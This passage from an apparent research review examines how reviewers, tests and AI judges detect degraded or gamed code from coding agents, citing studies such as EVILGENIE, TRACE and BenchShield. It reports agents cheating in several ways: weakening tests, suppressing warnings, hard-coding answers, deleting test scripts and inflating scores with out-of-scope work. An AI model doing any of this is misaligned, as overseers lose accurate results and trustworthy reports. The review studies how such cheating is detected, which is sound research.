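Settings files matter because one line can turn off a warning for a whole project. More than half of the Pylint projects in the earlier count had at least one warning turned off this way.

A review like this shows what changed but not why. *TensorBench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, therefore prohibits its reviewer from guessing at the agent's intent. The reviewer looks for old tests that the agent has weakened and new tests that check nothing, such as one that only asserts that a result has the same type as itself. The reviewer must quote a line as evidence for each finding and may not flag a test merely for being simple.

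The best evidence that such a rule helps is Wynter's experiment, in which agents deleted far more features when the checker didn't report deleted files. The experiment doesn't show how often the rule raises false alarms. The checker reported nothing to fix in 75 runs on changes with no planted defect, but those runs covered only five pull requests, and the agents left the code alone in all of them, so the rule was never tested on a legitimate deletion.

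No published study appears to give detection and false-alarm rates for rules that flag new suppressions, coverage exclusions, removed assertions or skipped tests. Two earlier results give a rough idea of how such rules might perform. In the hand-checked sample from the CodeCureAgent study, if a rule had flagged every warning the agent dismissed, about one in five flags would have been correct. In the Java projects that Milanese and colleagues examined, a rule against removing all of a test's assertions would rarely have raised an alarm, but it's unknown how many of those alarms would have been correct.

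*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) ran automatic checkers for ordinary bugs on 168 finished changes by coding agents, and all 31 findings were false alarms. Fourteen came from a rule about exact comparisons, which flagged code that was only comparing payment identifiers. When real problems are rare, a rule can be wrong every time it fires. Rules about gaming have one advantage because a tool can recognise a new suppression comment with near certainty, though it may be unclear whether the comment is justified.

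### Running both versions on the same inputs

Differential testing has five steps:

1. Build the old and new versions in identical environments.
2. Generate inputs that the program is supposed to accept.
3. Run both versions on each input and record the results, including any errors.
4. Repeat the runs that differ, to rule out random variation.
5. Decide whether each remaining difference is intended.

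Suppose an agent has to simplify the shop's `fee` function and submits this:

```python
def fee(total, member):
    return 0 if member or total > 50 else 5
```

The original gave free delivery on orders of 50 or more, but this version charges a non-member who spends exactly 50. Suite B checks orders of 60 and 10, so it still passes. Coverage stays at 100%, the complexity score doesn't change, and a linter reports nothing.

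If totals are whole numbers from 0 to 100 and a customer either is or isn't a member, there are 101 × 2 = 202 possible inputs. The two versions disagree on one of them. A tool could simply try all 202. If it draws 1,000 inputs at random instead, with repeats allowed, the chance of finding the difference is:

1 − (201/202)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%

The chance of finding the difference falls quickly as the number of possible inputs grows. If totals can include pence, only one of the 20,002 possible inputs gives a different result, so 1,000 random draws would find it about 5% of the time. A tool that tries values next to the numbers in the code, such as 49.99 and 50, would be much more likely to find it.

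The old version supplies the expected outputs, so nobody has to write them down, but the comparison can't find a bug that was already there. If the old `fee` had its 0 and 5 swapped, a rewrite that kept the bug would show no differences, and one that fixed it would differ on all 202 inputs. A new feature has no old version to compare with, so a team would need tests written from the specification, like the held-out tests in SpecBench.

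The two methods find almost entirely different edits:

| Edit | Differential review | Differential testing |
|---|---|---|
| Suppress a warning | Finds it | No difference |
| Exclude a line from coverage | Finds it | No difference |
| Remove an assertion from a test | Finds it | No difference |
| Charge for orders of exactly 50 | No rule matches | Finds it if it tries that input |
| Remove the member condition from `fee` | No rule matches | Finds it |
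| Split a function at an arbitrary line | No rule matches | No difference |

Neither method can judge an arbitrary split. However, Chapados and colleagues recalculated the score after putting single-use helpers back into the functions that call them, which shows how much of an improvement depends on splitting.

A variation of differential testing can check new tests. *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests Is Not Weaker Than Human-authored* (2026) runs the tests added in a commit against the code from before that commit. If a test still passes, it doesn't detect what the commit changed. One such test used an input for which the old and new rules both returned true. Suite A would fail this check too, since it passes on almost any version of `fee`. But a good test can also pass on both versions, for instance if it checks behaviour the change was supposed to preserve.

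### Refactorings that change behaviour

Refactoring means restructuring code without changing what it does. An agent that simplifies a function to lower its complexity is refactoring, so it is fair to judge the new version against the old one.

*A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings* (Dristi and Dwyer, 2026) tested six models this way: CodeLlama, Codestral, StarChat2, Qwen-2.5, Olmo-3 and GPT-4o. Each model had to simplify 364 small Python programs and, separately, make them faster. The models were told to return a program unchanged if it could not be improved safely. The researchers then ran the old and new versions on 1,000 or 2,000 generated inputs, depending on the kind of program, and counted a refactoring as different if any output differed. They excluded refactorings that failed to compile or took too long, which left 3,538.

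| Collection of problems | Existing tests per problem | Refactorings compared | Changed behaviour | Of those, passed the existing tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 7.7 | 1,507 | 333 (22.1%) | 69 (20.7%) |
| MBPP | 3.0 | 766 | 194 (25.3%) | 42 (21.6%) |
| APPS | 21.2 | 1,265 | 406 (32.1%) | 91 (22.4%) |
| All | | 3,538 | 933 (26.4%) | 202 (21.7%) |

The share that changed behaviour ranged from 19% for GPT-4o to 35% for Codestral. These are old models, and they had one attempt at each program and could not run it. A current coding agent would run the tests and repair most of what failed.

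The last column is therefore more relevant to agents, because an agent can't find those mistakes by running the existing tests. Assuming every faithful refactoring passed its tests, about 7% of the refactorings that passed (202 of 2,807) had changed what the program did. Having more tests didn't reduce the share of mistakes that the tests missed. APPS has by far the most tests per problem, but its tests missed a slightly larger share than those in the other two collections, perhaps because many APPS tests take the same path through the code.

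Much of the work in this kind of study is describing which inputs are valid. In the refactoring experiment, GPT-4 proposed the rules for each program and people checked them. *DIFUZZI* (Dristi and Dwyer, 2026) describes a tool that automates this step. A language model writes a small program that turns random bytes into valid inputs. The tool tests that program on 100 random byte sequences and sends it back for repair if it crashes or produces inputs that the original code rejects. The tool then compares the two versions of the code on up to 1,000 distinct inputs, favoring those that reach parts of either version that earlier inputs did not reach.

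In a trial on 500 pairs of Python and Java programs, the tool detected every pair in which a single small edit had changed the behaviour. It detected 92% of the pairs of independently written programs that behaved differently. The benchmarks' tests determined which pairs differed, so the tool may have missed differences that those tests also miss. The differences it reports are real, because it has run both versions and they behaved differently.

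The tool compares only returned values and printed output, and it needs programs that can run on their own. The first version of the shop's `checkout` function charges a card and returns nothing. If an agent changed the amount charged, the tool would report no difference. A team would also have to record and compare the calls to the payment service to catch that change.

### Changes that only add types

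Some changes shouldn't affect the running program at all, so they can be checked without generating inputs. *AgenticTyper* (Pohle, 2026) uses this to keep agents from breaking old JavaScript projects while adding type declarations. After each edit, the system compiles the code to plain JavaScript, which strips out the types, then compares the result with the compiled original and alerts the agent to any difference.

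On two company codebases totaling 81,000 lines, the agents cleared all 633 type errors in 20 minutes for about $25, without changing the compiled program. An unchanged compiled program is a stronger guarantee than a comparison on random inputs, because identical programs behave the same on every input.

A match between the compiled code before and after a change doesn't guarantee that the types are good. The agents cleared many of the errors by suppressing them, leaving an average of 409 suppressions, of which Pohle judged 26 avoidable. A suppression is only a comment, so compilation removes it just as it removes a proper type.

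The comparison can favour the wrong repair. In the earlier TypeScript example, it would accept `entered as any`, which leaves both the wrong bill and the compiled program unchanged. It would reject `Number(entered)`, which fixes the bill by changing the compiled program. Pohle allows for this by having agents suppress an error that reveals a real bug and mark it for a person to look at, so the method depends on reviewing new suppressions. A planned later stage would add checks for missing values. Because these do change the compiled program, that stage would rely on tests or manual checks instead of the comparison.

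### Why a difference is not yet a defect

A bug fix is supposed to make the new version differ from the old one, so one alternative is to compare the agent's fix with the project developers' fix. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, did this for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from Python projects. They examined 877 patches that had passed the benchmark's tests, drawn from three agent systems.

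The benchmark runs only the test files that the developers edited for their own fix. When Wang and colleagues ran all of each project's tests, 68 of the 877 patches failed. They then used a tool called PatchDiff to look for further differences:

1. It runs the existing tests to find out which functions lead to the code that either patch changed.
2. For up to ten of those functions, it asks a small language model to write tests that pass with one patch and fail with the other.
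3. It repairs tests that fail with both patches, in up to two rounds.
4. It runs each test 20 times with each patch, and keeps the test only if one patch passes every time and the other fails at least once.

PatchDiff flagged 260 patches. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair*, reassessed the results and worked out how the two checks overlap:

| | PatchDiff found a difference | PatchDiff found none | Total |
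|---|---|---|---|
| Failed the full developer tests | 45 | 23 | 68 |
| Passed the full developer tests | 215 | 594 | 809 |
| Total | 260 | 617 | 877 |

Neither check could replace the other. The generated tests missed a third of the patches that the developers' tests had caught, but flagged 215 patches that had passed the developers' tests.

But Wang and colleagues checked only 77 of the 260 flagged patches by hand, and found 22 wrong, 4 correct and 51 uncertain. Between 29% and 95% of the flags in this sample were therefore real defects, depending on how many of the uncertain patches were wrong.

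One of the wrong patches resembles the silenced warnings described earlier. In SymPy, a mathematics library, a check meant to reject points with imaginary coordinates was also rejecting valid points whenever a certain setting was off. The developers corrected the check, but the agent's patch skipped it whenever the setting was off, so SymPy also accepted points with imaginary coordinates.

A typical uncertain case came from a plotting library that failed to save some figures. With the agent's patch, a saved and reloaded figure loses its canvas, the object it is drawn on, while the developers' fix keeps the canvas available. The issue was only about getting saving to work, so it doesn't settle which behaviour is right. In other uncertain cases, a test may use an input the program was never meant to accept, or the developers' fix may include a change unrelated to the issue.

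Wang and colleagues estimated from the hand-checked sample that about 11% of all patches that passed the benchmark were wrong. The estimate depends on the 77 patches being typical of the 260, and it counts only those judged certainly wrong. Wu and colleagues also point out that the 594 unflagged patches haven't been shown to be correct.

Wu and colleagues also describe an older study of patches to Java programs, in which false alarms were rarer. Random tests based on the developers' fixes caught 274 of 381 patches that earlier researchers had labelled as incorrect, and raised alarms on 16 of 257 labelled as correct. When the researchers checked those 16, they found that ten had been mislabelled and only six alarms were false.

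### Judging differences without a finished fix

When an agent writes the fix, the team reviewing it has no developer's fix to compare it with. Wu and colleagues therefore treat results like PatchDiff's as audits made with hindsight. In daily use, a team can compare the change only with the old code, and then has to work out which differences were intended.

Comparing code before and after a change can reveal differences in behaviour, but most of them are intended. *Regression Testing with a Natural Language Oracle* (Pradel, 2025) describes Testora, a tool that generates tests for a pull request and runs them on the code before and after it. In one trial, Testora found differences in 100 of 525 pull requests. Pradel labelled a separate set of 164 differences by hand and found that 25 were unintended, so a tool that reported every difference as unintended would have been right 15% of the time.

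Testora instead prompts a language model with five questions about each difference, including whether it is more than a change of wording, whether the test used valid inputs, and whether the result matches the pull request's description. With these questions, 58% of its reports were correct, and it found 60% of the unintended differences. A check took about 12 minutes and cost less than a cent.

One pull request to SciPy was meant only to let an entropy function accept more kinds of array. The developers merged it without noticing that the function now returned 2.5285 instead of 2.3588 for the same 14 numbers. An unintended difference isn't always harmful, though. Of 30 pull requests in which Testora found one, 11 had fixed a bug by accident.

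The method depends on an accurate description of the change. An agent often writes both the code and the description, so if it misunderstood the task, it may describe the mistake as intended. Comparing the differences with the original human request would be safer.

A newer tool, ORION, first lists which behaviours a change should preserve and which it should alter, then writes tests for both. Fu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Regression Detection for Pull Requests via Structured Oracles*, tried it on 77 Python pull requests known to have broken something and 77 that apparently hadn't. ORION flagged 49 of the harmful ones (64%) and 34 of the others (44%). Testora found only 23% of the same harmful pull requests.

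ORION raised far fewer alarms on everyday pull requests, giving 28 warnings on 1,459 recent pull requests from four large projects. Later changes had already removed the behaviour behind nine of the warnings. Of the other 19, nine looked like real bugs, and the projects' maintainers have confirmed eight. It's unclear which false-alarm rate another team should expect. Fu and colleagues recommend using the tool to advise reviewers but not to block merges.

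A filter that blocks suspicious changes can also block correct ones. Wu and colleagues describe an older filter, PATCH-SIM, which assumes that after a fix, tests that already passed should run much as they did before. In one sample, it rejected none of 29 correct machine-written patches, but 16 of 194 patches by the projects' own developers. In a later study of ten repair tools, it reduced the number of correct first choices from 176 to 127.

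Meta accepts many false alarms but makes them easy to dismiss. In *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta*, Becker, Chen and colleagues (2026) generated tests that pass on the old code and fail on a proposed change. After filtering the results, they contacted engineers about 41 changes. Eight had real bugs, four of which would have caused serious failures. The other 33 reports took up little time. Each report described what had changed, for example that an expression used to be true and is now false, and engineers could say within minutes whether that was expected, without having to debug a test.

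Meta's system also treats any specific change in behaviour as a sign of a real bug if the engineer says that the edit only restructures code or removes unused code. The same rule would suit an agent told to clear lint warnings or reduce complexity. Some warnings point to real bugs, so a difference in behaviour might be a repair, but the agent should have to explain it before anyone merges the change.

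## Can human or AI reviewers recognise degraded code by reading it?

Reviewers can often recognise degraded code by reading it, but this depends on the kind of defect and on what they can compare the code with. AI judges are good at spotting hard-coded answers in short programs. In a test on real pull requests, the best AI reviewers found only about a third of the known bugs. Another AI reviewer rejected nearly every change with a planted defect, but also more than half of the changes without one. There is much less evidence on human reviewers.

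### Checking code against what was asked

A semantic check compares what code means with what someone asked for. It can be a person's code review or an assessment by an LLM judge, a language model that reads code or an agent's record of work and evaluates its quality or honesty. It can also be a property, a rule from the specification that must hold for every input. Differential testing, by contrast, finds changes in behaviour but doesn't show which changes anyone wanted.

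The shop's price list implies a property of `fee(total, member)`, which is that a larger total never costs more to deliver:

if a ≤ b, then fee(b, member) ≤ fee(a, member)

A tool can check this by trying many pairs of totals. If someone swaps the 0 and the 5, a non-member pays nothing on an order of 10 but 5 on an order of 60, which breaks the rule. With whole-number totals from 0 to 100, about half of all random pairs fall on opposite sides of the threshold and expose the mistake, so ten pairs would all miss it about once in a thousand tries. Because the rule comes from the price list, the check works even if `fee` was wrong from the start.

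This property still holds if a programmer deletes "or member" or changes "at least 50" to "more than 50". Catching those mistakes takes two more properties, one stating that members never pay and another that an order of exactly 50 is free. No property of `fee` can show whether a suppression is justified or a function is split in a sensible place, so someone still has to read the code.

### Blatant cheating in short programs

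In *EVILGENIE*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) tested judges on fairly easy cases. They gave coding agents 154 hard programming-contest problems and left most of the tests in a folder the agents could read and edit. They then compared three ways to catch cheating: held-out tests, a check for edits to the test files, and an LLM judge that saw only the problem and the finished program. People reviewed the submissions that any of these methods flagged.

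Nine of the problems were ambiguous, for example because the tests accepted only one of several correct answers. On the 145 clear problems, GPT-5 caught every known cheat and raised one false alarm, GPT-4.1 made no mistakes, and the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo missed four cheats. On the ambiguous problems, GPT-5 missed two cheats and raised two false alarms. But these results rest on very few cases, because only 12 of the 308 submissions from the two agents were cheats. The study's percentages imply that only about four of the 12 were on clear problems.

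Held-out tests added little. Across three agents, 14 programs passed the visible tests and failed a held-out one. Seven were cheating, three used shortcuts that work only for some inputs, and four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an edge case. Three of Claude Code's shortcuts passed every test, including held-out ones. The check for edited files flagged Gemini CLI six times, once for changing the test script and five times for deleting it after the tests had passed. In all six cases, the program would have passed without the interference.

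People checked only a sample of the programs that none of the three methods flagged, so some cheats may have gone undetected. Contest programs are also short and have precise requirements, and Gabor and colleagues expect judges to do worse on larger codebases. They note that the judges in *ImpossibleBench* did worse on real software projects than on puzzles.

### Subtler cheating in longer sessions

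*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) presents a harder test called TRACE, a benchmark of 517 records of coding sessions, 268 of which include reward hacking. Claude Code wrote the records, with instructions to make the cheating subtle, and three software engineers checked them. The 54 kinds of hack include coverage gaming and code written to get past a complexity threshold.

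The best model, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when it judged one record at a time and 63% when it compared several side by side. These scores average two F1 scores, one for hacked records and one for clean ones, and are not the share of hacks caught. A judge can therefore score badly just by flagging too few records. When judging one record at a time, Claude Opus 4.5 was right every time it flagged one, but it flagged so few that it scored below 37%.

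Comparing sessions probably helps because the clean ones show the judge what ordinary work looks like. Judges also identified the type of hack more accurately when more of the sessions in a group were clean. They were better at recognising mechanical tricks, such as altered tests, than tricks that depend on context, such as using leaked information. Engineers did well on both, but engineers also set the correct answers, which gives people an advantage over the judges.

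Deshpande and colleagues read a sample of the judges' reasoning to find out why they missed hacks. Judges often excused a hack because the user in the session had accepted it or because the agent had openly described it. They also dismissed some very poor code as a mere engineering weakness. A team that cares about quality would want to know about that code whether or not it counts as cheating, so it should ask a judge about code quality as well as cheating.

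*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports higher detection rates in a later test of four open-weight judges on 1,577 coding records. The judges caught 67% to 87% of the hacks and wrongly flagged 3.5% to 11% of the other records. Kimi K2.5 caught the most hacks and had a false-alarm rate of 4.7%.

Even at those rates, most flags could be false alarms in everyday work, where cheating is rarer. If 20 of 1,000 sessions involved a hack, a judge with Kimi K2.5's rates would catch about 17 of them and also flag about 46 honest sessions, so about one flag in four would be correct.

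Many false alarms come from mistaking an honest failure for cheating. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026) studied this with an agent that matched orders to delivery records. This wasn't a programming task, but the agent could cheat in a similar way by dropping unfinished orders or marking them complete. With one prompt, a small Llama judge caught 13 of 14 cheating attempts but also flagged 20 of 35 honest failures. With another, it caught only four attempts and flagged no honest failures. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a more capable model, caught nine attempts and flagged one honest failure. Two simple rules caught all 14 with one false alarm, as expected, because they describe exactly the tricks that counted as cheating.

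The rules didn't cover another trick, in which the agent raised its percentage by adding orders from outside the task and completing them. A programmer could similarly raise a project's coverage by adding simple, fully tested functions. Gemini usually described the extra orders accurately but flagged none of the 30 cases, even when the prompt defined manipulation as anything that raises the score without real progress.

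A judge may also need to see more than the agent's transcript. In *BenchShield* (2026), a model received the task, transcript and outcome for 40 sessions, and its verdicts were right 36% of the time. It missed 65% of the hacks and wrongly flagged 62.5% of the honest sessions. A transcript shows what an agent tried, but it may not show whether a hack affected the score. To determine that, a judge needs evidence such as the grading program's code and a record of how that program reached the result.

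### Ordinary bugs in real pull requests

Code can get worse without any cheating, so reviewers also have to find ordinary bugs. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested four AI models on 174 pull requests that had introduced bugs into open-source Python projects. The researchers found these pull requests by tracing bugs that had already been fixed back to the changes that introduced them. Each model reviewed each pull request once in a single pass and once by repeatedly criticising and revising its own review.

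The best reviewers, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2 with repeated revision, found 33.7% and 33.0% of the known bugs, and 49% and 46% of the most severe ones. Gemini Code Assist, a commercial reviewer, found only 8.1% of the known bugs, although 78% of its comments were useful. A team that chose a reviewer because its comments seemed sensible could badly overestimate how many bugs it catches.

The test is harder than everyday review in some ways. The projects had merged all these pull requests, so it includes only bugs that people had missed or never looked for. The four models were given only the changes and couldn't run the code. Each pull request had just one labelled bug, so finding a different real bug didn't count towards the detection rate. But a model had already filtered out bugs it classified as ones a reviewer couldn't have prevented, and the tested models' training data may have included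 the public fixes.

The test can't show whether people would find more, because it includes no bugs that human reviewers caught at the time. People also disagree about what a good review comment is. Three experienced developers sorted 60 comments into those that found the known bug, other valid suggestions, and noise. Agreement between pairs of developers ranged from 0.48 to 0.75, where 1 is complete agreement. Merge decisions, such as the higher acceptance of agents' TypeScript pull requests, don't show whether reviewers can recognise degraded code either.

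### Planted defects and tests that check nothing

The most direct evidence on hollow tests comes from *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (Zhou, 2026), which describes agents that write tools for analysing X-ray data. Each new tool must pass automatic checks and then a review by an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which is given the code, the tests and the original instructions. Zhou submitted 65 changes with a planted defect and 69 without one.

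| Type of change | Submitted | Stopped by automatic checks | Stopped by AI reviewer | Got through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests that check nothing | 9 | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| Wrong result that the tests miss | 15 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| Wrong result that the tests expose | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Other planted defects | 37 | 12 | 25 | 0 |
| No planted defect | 69 | 0 | 40 | 29 |

The checks stopped 64 of the 65 defects, mostly because of the AI reviewer. With the review turned off, 46 defects got through. The reviewer caught all 15 wrong results that the tests missed, including a reversed sign and a mix-up of degrees and radians. With the review on, the only defect that got through was a test that checks nothing. This was partly chance, because the reviewer rejected the identical change in two other runs.

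The reviewer also rejected 40 of the 69 changes (58%) in which Zhou had not planted a defect. That figure may overstate the false-alarm rate, because the code could still have other problems and the reviewer's job included judging whether the tests were good enough. Suppose someone submits a correct version of `fee` with Suite B as its only tests, and a reviewer rejects it because no test tries an order of exactly 50. This experiment would count that rejection as a false alarm, although the gap in the tests is real.

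Most of the objections were of this kind. Zhou tried eight models as the reviewer, and the three GPT models made 113 such rejections between them. They criticised the tests in all 113 and also criticised the code in some. According to Zhou, most of the objections were about real weaknesses.

A reviewer can find a real weakness that isn't worth blocking a change for. The pipeline allows five submissions per tool, and each rejection uses one up. In 3 of 10 trials with Claude Sonnet 5 as the author, the pipeline ran out of submissions while the reviewer still had an objection. Less strict reviewers miss more defects. The eight models caught between 31 and 46 of the 47 defects that reached them and rejected between 0 and 40 of the changes with no planted defect. The three that caught the most defects also rejected the most of these changes.

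### Does a reviewer share the author's mistakes?

Zhou's reviewer usually came from a different company than the model that wrote the code, partly because models from the same family may share blind spots. Zietsman (2026) makes this argument in detail. Suppose the author and the reviewer each miss 20% of bugs. Only 4% of bugs get past both if their mistakes are unrelated (0.2 × 0.2), but 20% do if they miss the same bugs, which is as many as with no review.

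Zietsman argues that having a different model review the code isn't enough if the reviewer has no specification. Someone who reads `fee` without the price list can't tell whether free delivery should start at 50 or 60. Such a reviewer can only check the code against itself and general knowledge.

In three small experiments, Zietsman had AI models review functions that each contained one planted bug, without a specification. Claude caught all five textbook bugs every time, but bugs that broke rules from specialised fields were harder to catch. Four models, two of them based on Claude, never noticed that a function broke a rule for recording medical diagnoses. Another function swapped the fuel reserves for jet and piston aircraft. Claude said the wrong values were correct in all five attempts, while Gemini caught the swap every time. A second model can therefore help, but it may lack the same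 knowledge as the first. Runnable specifications caught every bug, though they were written by someone who knew where the bugs were. The experiments covered only 15 functions, so they illustrate the argument but are weak evidence of how large the problem is.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) describes a larger test, with 150 errors planted in code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Two reviews by the same Claude model, each in a new session, found 42.7% of the errors. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%. This fits the shared-mistakes argument, but the mixed pair didn't find significantly more errors than two reviews by GPT-5.4. The gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer, rather than from using a different model from the one that wrote the material.

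The reviewer's ability matters. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 review and rewrite their own and each other's solutions to 116 contest problems. The reviewer could not run the code. The table shows the share of final programs that passed hidden tests.

| Author | No review | Reviewed by Claude | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
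| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

Having a different model review the code is not enough to improve it. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's programs, it fixed three that failed and broke 13 that worked. GPT-5.5 also improved its own programs considerably by reviewing them, so a model can catch many of its own mistakes.

A reviewer can also be independent by working without the author's conversation and reasoning. In *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 built three small services from written specifications and tested them. A new session of the same model then wrote its own tests, first from the specifications alone and later with access to the code. On average, the new session's tests caught 95% of 46 planted faults, compared with 85% for the builder's tests. When GPT-5.5 wrote the second set of tests instead, they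 also caught 85%.

In this study, starting a new session helped but using a model from another company did not, though the researchers compared only one pair of models. The second session also did extra work, including writing tests for mutants that its first tests had missed, so some of its advantage may come from that work rather than from its independence.

Independent tests can also be wrong. Fewer than 1% of the new Claude session's tests demanded incorrect behaviour, and a few more demanded behaviour that the specification left open. Requiring every test to pass would still have blocked a correct program in 8 of 15 runs. (This count excludes failures that a fault in the researchers' own test program caused.)

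People can also make the same mistakes as one another. Sion and April cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, which found that programs written independently tended to fail in related ways. These studies support using a fresh reviewer with a specification more strongly than using a reviewer from another company.

### Why the detection rates can't be ranked

Zhou's reviewer caught 98% of the defects that reached it, while the best reviewer in *CR-Bench-v2* found 34%. These rates aren't directly comparable because the defects were so different. Zhou's came with instructions that described what the code should do. Those in *CR-Bench-v2* were real bugs that projects had merged, and some may have depended on code the reviewer couldn't see. The cheats in *EVILGENIE* were often easier to recognise than either kind of defect, since a table of hard-coded answers is visible in the program itself.

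The reviewers also differed in how freely they could object. A reviewer that rejects every change catches every defect, so a detection rate means little without a false-alarm rate from the same test. False-alarm rates aren't always comparable either, because Kezendirane counted honest failures that a judge called cheating, while Zhou counted rejected changes, which often had real weaknesses.

Comparing reviewers on the same defects avoids these problems, but small tests can still mislead. In *We Fixed the Scorer First*, Kwon (2026) ran several AI review set-ups three times on each of eight planted defects. One set-up found the defect in 22 of 24 runs and another in 14. This difference was not statistically significant after Kwon allowed for the repeated runs (p = 0.0625). A set-up that finds a defect once will often find it again, so the test is closer to eight observations than 24. Treating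 all 24 runs as independent makes the difference look significant (p = 0.017).

None of these studies reports how often reviewers catch an unjustified suppression or a function split at an arbitrary line. TRACE includes code that games a complexity limit, but the engineers who checked the records rejected more of the examples on subjective topics like this one. Without agreement on which splits are arbitrary, researchers would struggle to measure how well anyone recognises them.
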